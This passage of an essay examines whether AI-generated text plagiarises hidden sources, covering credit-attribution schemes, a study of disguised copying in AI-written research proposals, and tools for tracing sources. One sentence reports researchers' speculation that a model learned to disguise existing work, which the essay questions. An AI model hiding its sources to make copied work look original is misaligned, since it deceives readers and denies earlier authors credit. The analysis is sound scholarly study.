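Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that this problem is general, because no method can both give every listed contributor its exact Shapley share and stop people from gaining by listing themselves under several names. They propose grouping copies and near-copies and counting each group once. In their tests on artificial data, contributors who submitted duplicates under extra names earned 1.74 times their honest share under the ordinary Shapley method, and 0.96 times after grouping. But whether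 a textbook's restatement of the historian's thesis belongs in the same group as the book depends on whether the textbook's author took the thesis from the book, which is what an investigator would be trying to find out.

The method also doesn't settle whether the historian deserves more credit than the textbook authors for publishing first. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for paying news publishers whose reporting AI systems use in their answers. One divides the credit for a fact equally among all the publishers that reported it, another gives all the credit to whoever reported it first, and the third rewards publishers for supplying what the others lack. The paper proves that all three are Shapley values.

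The rules differ in what *v* measures. If a group of sources is worth whatever it can supply, the three documents get equal shares. If a group is worth only what its members were first to publish, the historian gets all 80 points and the textbooks get none. The four conditions apply only after someone has decided what counts as a contribution, so they don't determine how to divide credit between the historian and the textbook authors. Mobius and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is normative. The first-publisher rule is closer to scholarly custom, but it too can give the wrong result, since the author of textbook B may have reached the thesis independently.

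### Is there a threshold for credit?

Nobody expects a footnote with a thousand names, so some contributions must be too small to acknowledge, but it is hard to say where the threshold is.

One candidate standard comes from lawsuits over harmful products, in which some American courts have required evidence that the product at least doubled the plaintiff's risk. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 case about silicone breast implants. If exposure at least doubles the risk, at least half of the cases among exposed people are due to it, so it is "more probable than not" that the exposure caused the plaintiff's illness. The historian's book easily meets this standard, since it raises the chance from 10% to 90%. The obscure article raises it only to 12% and would need to raise it to 20% to pass.

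A court needs such a rule because it has to reach a verdict on incomplete evidence. The rule is for deciding whether there was any dependence, not how large a contribution must be to deserve credit. It also fails in the three-document case, where adding any one document to the other two does not raise the chance at all.

A minimum share would be no better. Suppose a source needs a share of at least 5 points to receive credit. With sixteen interchangeable documents, each share is exactly 5, and a seventeenth would push all of them below the minimum. The historian would lose the credit because one more textbook had repeated the thesis.

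Sometimes every source should fall below the threshold, as when a thousand people wrote down the same observation because it was common knowledge. But if 999 of them got it from the historian, the historian deserves as much credit as if nobody had repeated it. Equal division gives each person 0.08 points in both cases. I don't think any threshold on these shares can be principled, because the shares ignore how the idea spread from one author to another.

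### Obliteration by incorporation

Scientists customarily use an idea without naming its source once it has become part of their field's accepted knowledge. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Merton argued in 1988 that many such omissions don't really break the rule that authors should acknowledge their sources, because informed colleagues recognize the tacit reference.

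Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often this happens. They used software to find phrases in physics papers that point to one particular discovery, such as "quantum discord", which specialists associate with a 2001 paper. They then counted the papers that used the phrase without citing the original work, and called these hidden citations. Over 343 topics, foundational papers had on average almost as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, a ratio of 0.98 to 1. The 1981 paper that introduced the theory of cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many. (Meng and colleagues warn that figures for individual papers are provisional, because their method works on topics.)

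The more physicists mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its founding paper. The number of citations the topic already had made almost no difference. So frequent discussion of a topic, more than its citation count, seems to make authors feel that a reference is unnecessary.

A hidden citation keeps the name of the discovery. A student who doesn't know what quantum discord is can look up the phrase and soon find the 2001 paper. Chatbots also leave out the names behind ideas that have become standard, but the comparison is a weak defence of them because their text may not give the reader a phrase to look up. The chatbot's paragraph on town walls has no such phrase, and even if the historian had coined one, the model might have reworded it.

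Physicists stop citing a discovery after citing it for a long time, so its authors have usually been recognized by then. But a language model can omit Smith's article even though hardly anyone has ever cited it.

Merton's point about informed colleagues suggests a better test than a numerical threshold. An author can leave out a citation if informed readers could supply it themselves. The test is vague and its results will vary between fields, but it fits the two reasons Merton gives for citing, which are to lead readers to the evidence and to give the earlier author recognition. Leaving out a reference does little damage to either purpose when everyone in the field knows the source.

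### Citing the nearest source or the whole corpus

The student might still try to acknowledge her sources roughly. Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars use plagiarism software, academic search tools or language models to check whether AI-generated passages resemble existing work. The student could then cite the closest match.

The closest match may not be the right one. If textbook A happens to use wording like the chatbot's, she will cite textbook A and miss the historian. Mobius and colleagues measured this problem in news. They examined the facts and comments cited in AI-generated answers to 1,974 search-engine queries about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. Among the articles retrieved for a given query, 86.2% of these items seemed to come from only one publisher. In an index of all the collected articles, only 27.2% did, and the average item had 22.4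 publishers. So someone who finds a single match in a handful of search results has little reason to think it is the only one, let alone the original.

Still, a citation to the wrong textbook is often useful. Meng and colleagues found that when physicists didn't cite a founding paper, they often cited a review, a book or a later application instead. In most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of these hidden citations came with a reference to something that did cite the founding paper, so a reader could reach the original in two steps. The student can also word her note so that it is true whatever the model drew on. If she writes "Textbook A makes a similar argument", she points the reader to the book without claiming that her paragraph came from it.

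Alternatively, she could credit everything at once, with a note that the passage draws on the model's training data. Earp and colleagues offer a sample disclosure like this, with a warning that the training data may have included similar published work. They concede that it gives the earlier authors no credit. It also doesn't show which sentences contain someone's distinctive idea. I think it is worth including as a warning, but it doesn't replace a citation.

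### Paying a common fund

Wang and colleagues propose that an AI company share part of its revenue among the owners of the copyrighted works it trained on, rather than name its sources. Each owner's share is calculated using the Shapley value. They measure the value of a set of works by how likely a model trained on it would be to generate the same output as the company's model. In one of their experiments, when the model generated paintings in a given artist's style, the largest shares went to that artist's collection.

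To calculate the shares exactly, a company would have to train a model on every combination of sources. With five collections there are 32 combinations, and with twenty there are more than a million. Wang and colleagues say the scheme would work best with a few large owners, and the shares of very small sources would be tiny and noisy. The company could estimate shares for a sample of outputs, since a fund only has to get the totals roughly right. This is an advantage over citation, where an error about a single paragraph matters.

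Another result from Wang and colleagues shows a weakness in paying by percentage. They asked an image model for a Coca-Cola logo, although Coca-Cola was not among the four brands whose owners were to share the money. The four received nearly equal shares, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the method does not favour anyone unfairly. But equal shares don't show whether all four contributed a lot or nothing, and a fund that always pays out in full would pay them either way.

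For news, Mobius and colleagues avoid retraining by recording which publishers reported each fact, and when. Established outlets with large newsrooms would receive 42% of the money under equal division, and between 46% and 50% if everything went to the first publisher. The second figure is a range because the records are poor. Of the 7,553 web pages in their data, 966 had no publication time, and 3,043 had a time of exactly midnight, which probably means that only the date was known. Establishing who first made an argument about medieval towns will be much harder than establishing who first reported a news story from the same summer. Their system also covers only text that a search engine retrieves, whereas the student's paragraph came from the model's weights.

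Even a perfect fund would not settle the question of plagiarism. Martin says that ghostwriters can be plagiarised even though they are paid, and notes that copyright fees usually go to publishers, not to the journalists who wrote the stories. Merton held that scientists' only property right in their discoveries is recognition by their peers. If an AI company paid the historian a few pence, the historian's colleagues or a hiring committee would not learn from the payment whose thesis the student had published.

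### Giving up individual credit

The most radical proposal is to stop caring who had an idea. Earp and colleagues end by asking whether scholarship should reward the joint production of knowledge by people and machines instead of individual credit. Martin considers a guaranteed income for everyone, with all creative work going straight into the public domain. Authors could then afford to write without protecting their claims to the work.

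Merton's account of science gives a reason for caution. In the seventeenth century many researchers kept their results secret. Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's *Transactions*, persuaded them to publish by guaranteeing them the honour for what they disclosed. If scientists share their results in exchange for recognition, taking it away may bring back some of the secrecy, and a guaranteed income would replace the money but not the recognition. Readers would also still need references to check whether the claim about artillery is true.

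Martin more modestly suggests dividing intellectual life into a domain where credit matters, such as scientific papers, and one where it doesn't, such as brainstorming or the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. People already do something like this, since hardly anyone cites sources in conversation. However, text moves between the two domains. The paragraph on town walls needed no credit while the student was reading it on her screen, but it did once she put it in an article under her own name. By then, someone had to find the sources that the chatbot had left out.

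## How often hidden sources can be found

The student searched for her paragraph's wording with a search engine and found no source. A specialist who expects to find a source can often do better. An experiment on AI-written research provides the best measurement of how much better.

### Readers who expect to find a source

Gupta and Pruthi gave their 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on twelve topics in language technology. Gupta and Pruthi generated them with a system that Chenglei Si and others had built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. An expert on each topic received five proposals and chose three to examine. The other 14 were showcase examples: four proposals published by Si's group and ten papers from The AI Scientist, a program that writes whole research papers.

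The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for how closely its method matched earlier work. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, settled by a source's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
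| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes the six cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors.

The table also shows that source authors replied about 18 of the experts' accusations and lowered six of them below a 4. If the unanswered accusations held up equally often, about 32% of the documents would count as plagiarised. The sample is small, though, and even if these 50 documents were a random draw from everything such systems write, 12 confirmed cases out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 37%.

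The study's design may have inflated the amount of plagiarism the experts found. Their instructions told them to assume that a proposal was probably a rephrased version of existing research, stated the study's hypothesis, and asked them to help support it. They could also choose which three of the five proposals to examine, and may have picked the ones whose source they had already spotted. Checking with the source authors removes part of this bias, although authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. More seriously, nobody searched human-written proposals under the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show that AI systems copy more than graduate students do.

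Other features of the design lower the figure. The experts had limited time, and no one knows the whole literature. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard their result as a lower bound.

Whatever the exact rate, finding hidden sources depended heavily on whether anyone looked for them. Si's group had earlier asked experts to rate proposals for novelty, and they judged the AI-written ones more novel than the human-written ones. But of the four proposals that the group published as examples, one received a confirmed 5 from Gupta and Pruthi's experts and another a confirmed 4. Three of The AI Scientist's ten example papers also received a confirmed 4 or 5. In total, 5 of these 14 examples did so, compared with 7 of the 36 new proposals.

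### One matched pair

One of the showpieces, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate how far to trust a language model's answer. The experts traced its method to "Generating with Confidence", a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and two co-authors.

| Step | AI-written proposal | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate five varied answers to a question | Generate several answers to a question |
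| 2 | Ask a model how well each pair of answers agrees | Calculate a similarity score for each pair |
| 3 | Build a "resonance graph" from the results | Treat each answer as a point in a network, with the scores as the strength of the links |
| 4 | Compute a "resonance score" from how central the answers are | Use the average distance from the centre as the measure of uncertainty |
| 5 | Convert the score into a calibrated estimate | Point out that the scores could easily be calibrated |

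Steps 1 and 2 alone would prove little, since anyone who wants to know how much a model's answers vary might ask it the same question several times and compare the results. Turning the comparisons into a network and measuring uncertainty from its centre is a more distinctive choice, and all five steps come in the same order. The match is imperfect at step 4, where the proposal suggests measures such as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, while the paper uses distance. But the researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed that it was plagiarism.

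Someone searching for "resonance graph" would miss the 2023 paper, which calls the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. The renaming doesn't establish that, because a system built to produce new-looking proposals could invent new names without anything like an intention to hide. No one retrained the model without the paper, so the case that the proposal drew on it rests on the detailed match and the dates. The paper appeared before the model's training data ended in April 2024.

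Newer systems may copy less, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) asked six experts to rate one proposal from each of five newer set-ups, including some that used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Saraogi and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems plagiarise less, but nobody searched for the proposals' sources, and Si's proposals had also received high novelty ratings.

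Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas, some of them from GPT-5.4, with the five papers that each system started from. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the ideas were on average 0.322 from their starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those papers. The AI ideas were therefore closer to their starting papers, but an idea can be close to a paper without copying it.

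### Recognising a source and finding one

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this. They checked how often each model correctly identified a proposal as plagiarised.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
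| The proposal and its true source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for academic papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own parametric memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Both models were right about 89% of the time when given the true source. Finding the source is evidently harder than recognising it, since Claude's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 20 when they had to find it first.

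Two dedicated tools did even worse than this. One was Turnitin, the text-matching service that many universities use, and the other was OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning. Neither detected any of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. OpenScholar listed the true source for one of the 12 documents with confirmed copying, and Turnitin listed it for none.

All 480 proposals in the test were copies, so a program that answered "plagiarised" every time would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't measure how often the models would wrongly flag original work.

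Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both kinds of error. They took 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026, too late for the judging model to have trained on them, and rewrote each in four ways. In the heaviest disguise, the argument started from a different theory and general figures replaced exact ones. Each checking program received a disguised paper and a pool of up to 20 papers, first with the true source in the pool and then without it.

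The plagiarism filter in the proposal system from Si's group caught all 380 disguised papers. It also rejected 359 of them when the source was missing from the pool, so its decisions hardly depended on the source. Liu, Zhao and their colleagues built a checker, ClaimNov, that splits a proposal into at most four claims, compares each with the claims of earlier papers, and passes the comparisons to a judge model. ClaimNov caught 367 of the disguised papers and identified the right source for 366 of them. With the source removed, it rejected only 18. It rejected just 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that matched work researchers went on to publish.

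This is a large improvement on the tools of 2024, but only in recognizing the true source among about 20 candidates. ClaimNov did much worse when only part of a text was borrowed. Liu, Zhao and their colleagues inserted one earlier paper's contribution into each of 100 otherwise new proposals. ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for only 25, partly because it often failed to identify the borrowed claim as a separate claim. A keyword ranking that gives more weight to rarer words put the right paper first for 74. Those proposals stated the borrowed idea explicitly, which a chatbot might not do.

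### Text merged from several sources

Most blended output has more than one source. In 2026, PAN, a series of text forensics contests that began in 2007, tested whether software could find every source. For the 2025 plagiarism contest, the organisers replaced paragraphs in genuine papers with AI-written ones. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) concede in *Overview of PAN 2026* that this was unrealistic and that simple comparisons of meaning could pick out the new paragraphs.

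*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement. The organisers had language models merge two to four published papers into a new one. A model combined the abstracts of two papers, shortened the result and wrote a full paper from it. It then merged any third source with the new paper in the same way, and any fourth with the result. Starting from abstracts helped because models that receive several whole papers tend to write a survey in which each source remains visible. The contestants had to find the sources of 200 such papers in a collection of 100,000.

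The winning team searched for each sentence separately, by keywords and by meaning, and combined the results. The ten papers it ranked highest contained 85% of the true sources on average, and the top hundred contained 96%. Searching for single sentences worked better than searching for longer passages, perhaps because a sentence is less likely to mix several sources.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. The organisers kept only merged papers that retained recoverable traces of their sources, and they acknowledge that a real plagiarist would not take care to leave any. Every merged paper had its sources in the collection. No merged paper had more than four sources, so a list of ten always included at least six papers that had contributed nothing. An investigator can use such a list to decide which papers to read, but it can't support an accusation by itself.

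Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, try to measure how much each candidate contributed. They take a language model with fixed weights and compute the probability it assigns to the suspicious text *P*, first on its own and then with a candidate source *S* placed before it. The score is

*D* = ln [*p*(*P* given *S*) / *p*(*P*)].

A language model predicts one token at a time, so the score is the sum of the tokens' gains. Suppose a suspicious paper on town walls puts the cost of a bastion at 1,340 florins. The model might give that figure a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the source and 1 in 2 with it. The gain is then ln 500, or about 6.2. Common phrases like "on the other hand" gain almost nothing, since the model could predict them anyway.

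On the 2026 contest data, re-ranking the 1,000 most likely candidates with this score raised the share of true sources ranked in the top ten from 86% to 90%. In a separate test on pairs of papers from the 2025 data, the score flagged 97% of the pairs with copying, but also about 20% of the pairs without it.

Texts on the same subject are especially likely to be flagged by mistake. Guo and colleagues applied the score to pairs of news articles about the same event, which they assumed had not copied each other. The simple average of the gains flagged 63% of the pairs, while a classifier that used the whole pattern of gains flagged only 2 of 1,600. They still caution that a high score does not prove that one text came from another, since a shared topic or vocabulary also makes text easier to predict. The score also measures only how much *S* helps the checking model predict the text, whereas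 counterfactual dependence concerns whether *S* made the text more likely when the original chatbot wrote it.

The student's editor could still borrow from these methods by searching for the paragraph's claims one at a time, starting with any numbers, which models rarely change when they paraphrase. But for two thirds of the contest papers, the sources included work in physics, and the collection consisted of papers that anyone can download. A thesis from a printed history of town walls may not be in any collection these tools search, and then the editor would do better to ask a historian of fortification.

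### Sources in plain view

Finding the source doesn't guarantee that it gets credit. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three language models write research proposals with an earlier paper in the prompt that had already established the central idea. Of the 175 results that human annotators could judge, the model acknowledged that the earlier paper was relevant in 137, but correctly credited it with the idea in only 61. For example, a model could cite a paper on search systems that look things up only when unsure, then present the same system as its own invention.

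In 71 proposals, some models presented a further feature as the new contribution, but 37 of those features were also in the same earlier paper. A proposal can therefore cite a paper in the right place and still plagiarize it, and an editor who only checks that the reference exists will miss the plagiarism.

Du and colleagues also tested ways of repairing 240 proposals that needed correction. A model fixed 11.7% of them when told only to revise the text, and 39.1% when given the earlier paper and told what it had established. Their own procedure, RINI, fixed 72.2%. It links each claim to a passage in the earlier paper, checks whether anything claimed as new survives the comparison, and then makes at most four small edits. In one repair, the model credited ColBERT, an existing search system, rather than the proposal with a method for matching words in a query to words in a passage. The model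 had to find the earlier paper itself only when it was told just to revise the text.

### Tracing text to training data

All these tools search the published literature. If a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can also search the texts the model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data for the largest model the system supports contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

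The system works in several steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long and contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens it keeps 23 stretches.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It ranks these documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

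This takes about four and a half seconds because the developers have sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole collection.

OLMoTrace's matches show which training documents a model may have learned a phrase from. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the words in fan fiction about hobbits. The line is famous from the film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably did not originate in the fan fiction. Liu, Blanton and their colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The search also fails when the wording has changed. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did much worse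 than a rival method on code passages longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match.

Without retraining the model, influence functions estimate how an output would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less. For each document, the program calculates the direction in which the document pushed the model's weights and how much a push in that direction changes the probability of the output. This could in principle detect a source whose wording has disappeared. But the calculation takes a lot of computation, and Liu, Blanton and their colleagues judged it unworkable for trillions of tokens. Researchers can search open training data for exact wording in seconds, but they cannot estimate at that scale how much an output depends on a given document.

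Memorisation is easier to measure, because the researcher starts with a known passage and multiplies the probabilities of its successive tokens, as with Chomsky's sentence. To have an even chance of continuing an opening with the exact next 50 tokens, the model must give each token a probability of about 98.6% on average. New prose is almost never that predictable, so a high result is strong evidence that the model trained on the passage or a copy of it. The *Harry Potter* result for Llama 3.1 70B is based on this kind of evidence.

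A low result doesn't show that a model made no use of a book's ideas, because a chatbot can restate the historian's thesis without being able to recite a sentence of her book.

### Whether closed training data make the question unanswerable

The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to something new or reproduced someone's work without credit. The answer for a given proof or paragraph depends on whether the training data contain something close to it, which outsiders can't check. Mossel concludes that claims of machine reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.

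He also describes how the error spreads. When a user asks whether a result is new, a chatbot typically reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user then announces a discovery. The user makes the false claim of originality, but the model omitted the source first.

Mossel wants any discovery credited to AI to be published with the code that trained the model, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full record of the conversation. The conversation record is the easiest to supply and, in a plagiarism case, often the most useful. If the student had saved hers, it would show whether she had pasted in the historian's chapter. Rerunning the conversation later would be a poor substitute, because companies keep updating their models.

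He is right that outsiders can't rule out a hidden source, but he overstates how much closed training data limits them. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found the earlier work behind 12 documents without seeing Claude's training data, because the sources were in the public literature. A single earlier paper can refute the claim that a result is new, so that claim passes Popper's test. The claim that a source exists somewhere is harder to refute, because a failed search never rules it out.

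Opening the training data would also help less than Mossel hopes. He admits that the earlier work might be worded differently or written in another language, and OLMoTrace finds only exact matches. Even if a document matched the output's meaning perfectly, the model might not have needed it.

Mossel also has weaker evidence for the retrieval of ideas than of wording. He cites experiments that extracted exact passages from models and expects the same of ideas. The confirmed cases in Gupta and Pruthi's study support him better, but they make up a quarter of the documents, and another 32% overlapped only partially with earlier work.

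Dates can help test for retrieval even when the training data is closed, because a model can't have retrieved a paper written after its training ended. Mossel suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge. Better answers about older results would suggest retrieval, although newer results may simply be harder.

The data behind ClaimNov allow a rough version of this check. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from 30 conference papers. A second model found that 407 of the ideas contained at least one contribution established by papers from after March 2026 and none established by the nearest earlier papers. Claude did not copy those contributions from the later papers, because its training data ended in January 2026. It might have taken them from older work outside the comparison, and the labels came from a model that compared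 each idea with only eight earlier papers. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that everything such a model writes is retrieval.

A proof can contain both original reasoning and plagiarism. A model could work out a new proof but include a lemma from somebody's thesis without credit. The lemma would still need a citation, so an investigator has to check each step of the proof.

### Detectors of machine-written text

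An editor who can't find a source may be tempted to run the student's paragraph through a detector of AI-written text instead. These programs estimate how likely a text is to be machine-written. Some learn from examples of human and machine writing, and others measure how predictable the text is to a language model. In a related method, watermarking, the developer of a language model hides a statistical pattern in its output that a program can look for later.

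Methods for detecting machine-written text do not compare it with earlier works. A detector gives a probability that a machine was involved, but no author, title or passage to compare with the text. Even a watermark that worked perfectly would identify only the chatbot that produced the text.

Machine involvement and copying can also each occur without the other. Guo and colleagues point out that a machine can write a text without reusing a particular source, and that reused material can survive thorough rewriting by a person. A student who retypes a chapter from a library book should pass a detector of machine-written text, while one who asks a chatbot to polish her own argument may fail it, though she has taken nobody's ideas.

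Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple program on the words in the titles of human papers and AI proposals, and it told the two apart 94.2% of the time. That program could help a reviewer decide which submissions to examine more closely. But it learned the style of AI titles, and the two documents that the experts judged completely original may have the same style as the twelve confirmed copies. The experts had to find the earlier papers to tell these two groups apart.

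Where a journal or university requires authors to disclose AI use, a positive result from an AI classifier is still evidence that the writer concealed using a chatbot. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also distinguish AI use from plagiarism in research papers, where many conferences now allow some AI-written text. They argue that plagiarism detection has to identify the uncredited reuse of ideas and text, and that an AI classifier alone is not enough for this.

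## What is wrong with using work that nobody can credit

The student may have harmed someone even if her editor never finds an earlier work behind her paragraph. Earp and colleagues built *The Provenance Problem* around an imaginary case that makes this hard to deny.

A scholar with half an argument types fragments of it into ChatGPT. The model returns a clear paragraph, and the scholar feels that this is what they were trying to say, edits it lightly, and publishes it. But the paragraph's ideas, and the order in which they come, closely follow Smith (1975), an obscure article by someone the scholar has never heard of. The model trained on Smith's article along with countless others, but it does not mention the article and may be unable to trace the paragraph back to it. The published essay relies on Smith's distinctive ideas without giving Smith credit.

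Earp and colleagues say that this looks like a "perpetratorless crime". They don't think the scholar has plagiarised in the conventional sense, because the scholar did not mean to deceive anyone and could not have cited a paper without knowing it existed. Helgesson and Eriksson's definition requires neither intent nor knowledge, so on their account the scholar has plagiarised if the paragraph came from Smith's paper. Either way, Smith has a complaint, which is different from the one readers have.

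### Unearned credit and denied credit

Earp and colleagues point out that even cryptomnesia, where the writer has honestly forgotten the source, can do two distinct wrongs. The writer receives unearned credit, along with the jobs and standing that may follow from it, and the earlier author doesn't get the credit she is due.

Unearned credit and denied credit usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A student who hands in an essay that a friend wrote for him takes unearned credit, but the friend may be happy to go uncredited. Earp and colleagues describe the reverse case. A senior colleague who read Smith's paper decades ago, and has since forgotten it, gives a younger scholar advice shaped by it. The younger scholar can thank the colleague at length and so claim no undeserved credit, but Smith still goes unnamed.

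Disclosing the use of AI works like thanking the colleague. Earp and colleagues imagine the fullest possible disclosure, in which the scholar publishes the prompts, the unedited reply, and a marked-up copy showing every later change. Readers could then see exactly what the scholar contributed and would not credit the scholar with the rest. But those files trace the text back only as far as the model, and Smith's name does not appear in them.

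Likewise, if the student adds a note that ChatGPT wrote the paragraph on artillery and that she changed two words, she has been honest about her own work. But the historian whose thesis the paragraph may contain gains only a small chance that a reader who knows the subject will be prompted by the note to write in and name the book.

Most disclosures are much vaguer than this, and they may not even address unearned credit. Lemley and Ouellette object that requiring authors to disclose AI use does not distinguish correcting typos, which almost everyone accepts, from having a model compose the thesis and most of the text. A statement that ChatGPT helped with "portions of this manuscript" leaves readers to guess which it was. Publishing every conversation would show them, but Earp and colleagues note that a day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, that the logs may contain private information,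 and that people may write less creatively when they know others will inspect the whole process. A note saying which passages the model drafted, and whether it supplied the idea or only the wording, gives readers most of what they need.

Authors should declare whatever supplied something for which readers would otherwise credit them. This answers a question Berry (2025) raises in *Provenance Anxiety*: why should scholars declare language models when nobody declares a spell-checker, a search engine or the software that formats references, which also shape what people read and write? A spell-checker rarely supplies anything of this kind, but a word processor with a built-in language model does when it writes an argument, even if the author never opened a separate chatbot.

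### Whether the model has to have used Smith's paper

Earp and colleagues think Smith has a complaint only if her paper helped produce the paragraph. The worked example of the 1,000 training runs showed that hardly anyone can check this for a real paragraph.

4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a post on a physics blog, offers a way round the difficulty. It argues that academic citations mostly record priority, meaning who published an idea first, and make almost no attempt to record provenance, meaning whose work influenced whom. An author who leaves out the first paper on a topic can expect emails asking for a citation, and a reviewer may insist on one, but probably no one will complain if the author leaves out the textbook they learned the idea from. People thank colleagues for "helpful discussions" in the acknowledgements, but no one counts those thanks when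 deciding whom to hire.

The post's example is Yang–Mills theory in physics, which is named after the two people who published it first. Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and done most of the key calculations, but he did not publish because the theory did not appear to describe the real world. There is evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli about it.

This weakens one part of Earp and colleagues' argument, since the chain of credit they fear language models will break was never complete. But it strengthens Smith's position. If Smith published first, she deserves a citation whether or not the model used her paper, just as the mathematician who independently proved a theorem should cite the 1931 proof once she knows of it. An editor who finds Smith's paper can therefore ask for a reference and need not estimate what the model would have written without the paper. The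 paper's influence on the model's text still matters when deciding whether the scholar plagiarised Smith or only missed her paper in a literature search.

Crediting whoever published an idea first does not help every source. Suppose Smith had only restated an idea from 1960, but in an unusually clear form that the model then followed. By custom, the author from 1960 would get the credit, and even a carefully referenced article would not mention Smith's contribution.

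### Five explanations of the wrong

When nobody can name the source, how much of the complaint still holds depends on why plagiarism is wrong and on what the student's paragraph contains. It may restate one unknown historian's thesis, repeat a point that thousands of people have made, or make an argument that nobody had made before.

Many people think of plagiarism as theft. Fishman objected that the victim still has the text, but Martin describes a version that avoids this objection, in which the plagiarist steals credit and gains at the victim's expense. Even this version fits Smith's case poorly. If the scholar had never opened ChatGPT, they would have written something else and still not cited her, so the essay has not deprived her of a citation. She may lose some later, if readers who meet the idea in the essay cite the essay instead of her. Brake, Lee and Friedman (2026) mention a closer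 comparison, trespass, in *Not All Authors Are Equal*. A trespasser violates the landowner's rights even without damaging the land. Scholars let one another use their ideas on condition of a citation, and the essay used Smith's idea without citing her. The comparison fails when thousands of people have made the same point, because no one owns it, or when nobody has made it, because there is nothing to trespass on. Startari's complaint of structural appropriation does cover the case of thousands, but it is directed at the AI companies, not the student.

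A false claim to credit is wrong for a different reason. Someone who signs an argument they did not work out tells readers that they did, which is untrue whatever the real source. The claim is therefore wrong in all three situations. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems similarly argues that copying from a machine might be harmless if harm to the creator were the main reason to prohibit plagiarism, but that plagiarism also does serious harm that does not involve the creator. The size of the claim varies. A historian gains almost nothing by leaving out a reference for a point found in every textbook, because colleagues give no credit for it. A student gains more, because her teacher takes even a textbook point as evidence that she understands it and can explain it.

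Plagiarism also distorts who gets credit, which misleads universities because they hire, promote and fund people partly for the ideas they seem to have had. In Smith's case a committee would think too well of the scholar and too little of Smith. If Smith retired long ago, only the error about the scholar matters much in practice. When there are thousands of contributors, none of their careers depends on one missing footnote. But the committee would still overrate the scholar, even if nobody had the idea before, and a rival who argues without a chatbot may lose a job because of it. Earp and colleagues worry most about the combined effect of many such omissions. If models reproduce the same people's work in article after article, those people could shape a field without appearing in its references.

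Earp and colleagues put more weight on injustice to a person as a knower, an idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Fricker's classic cases involve prejudice, as when listeners doubt a witness because of her sex or race. Earp and colleagues argue that a person can suffer this kind of wrong without any prejudice. Readers take up Smith's ideas without connecting them to her, so the omission erases her as the person who had them. One might object that nobody has doubted Smith, and that the scholar has unknowingly agreed with her. Still, this account explains why the omission might matter to Smith even if she has retired and no longer needs the citation for her career.

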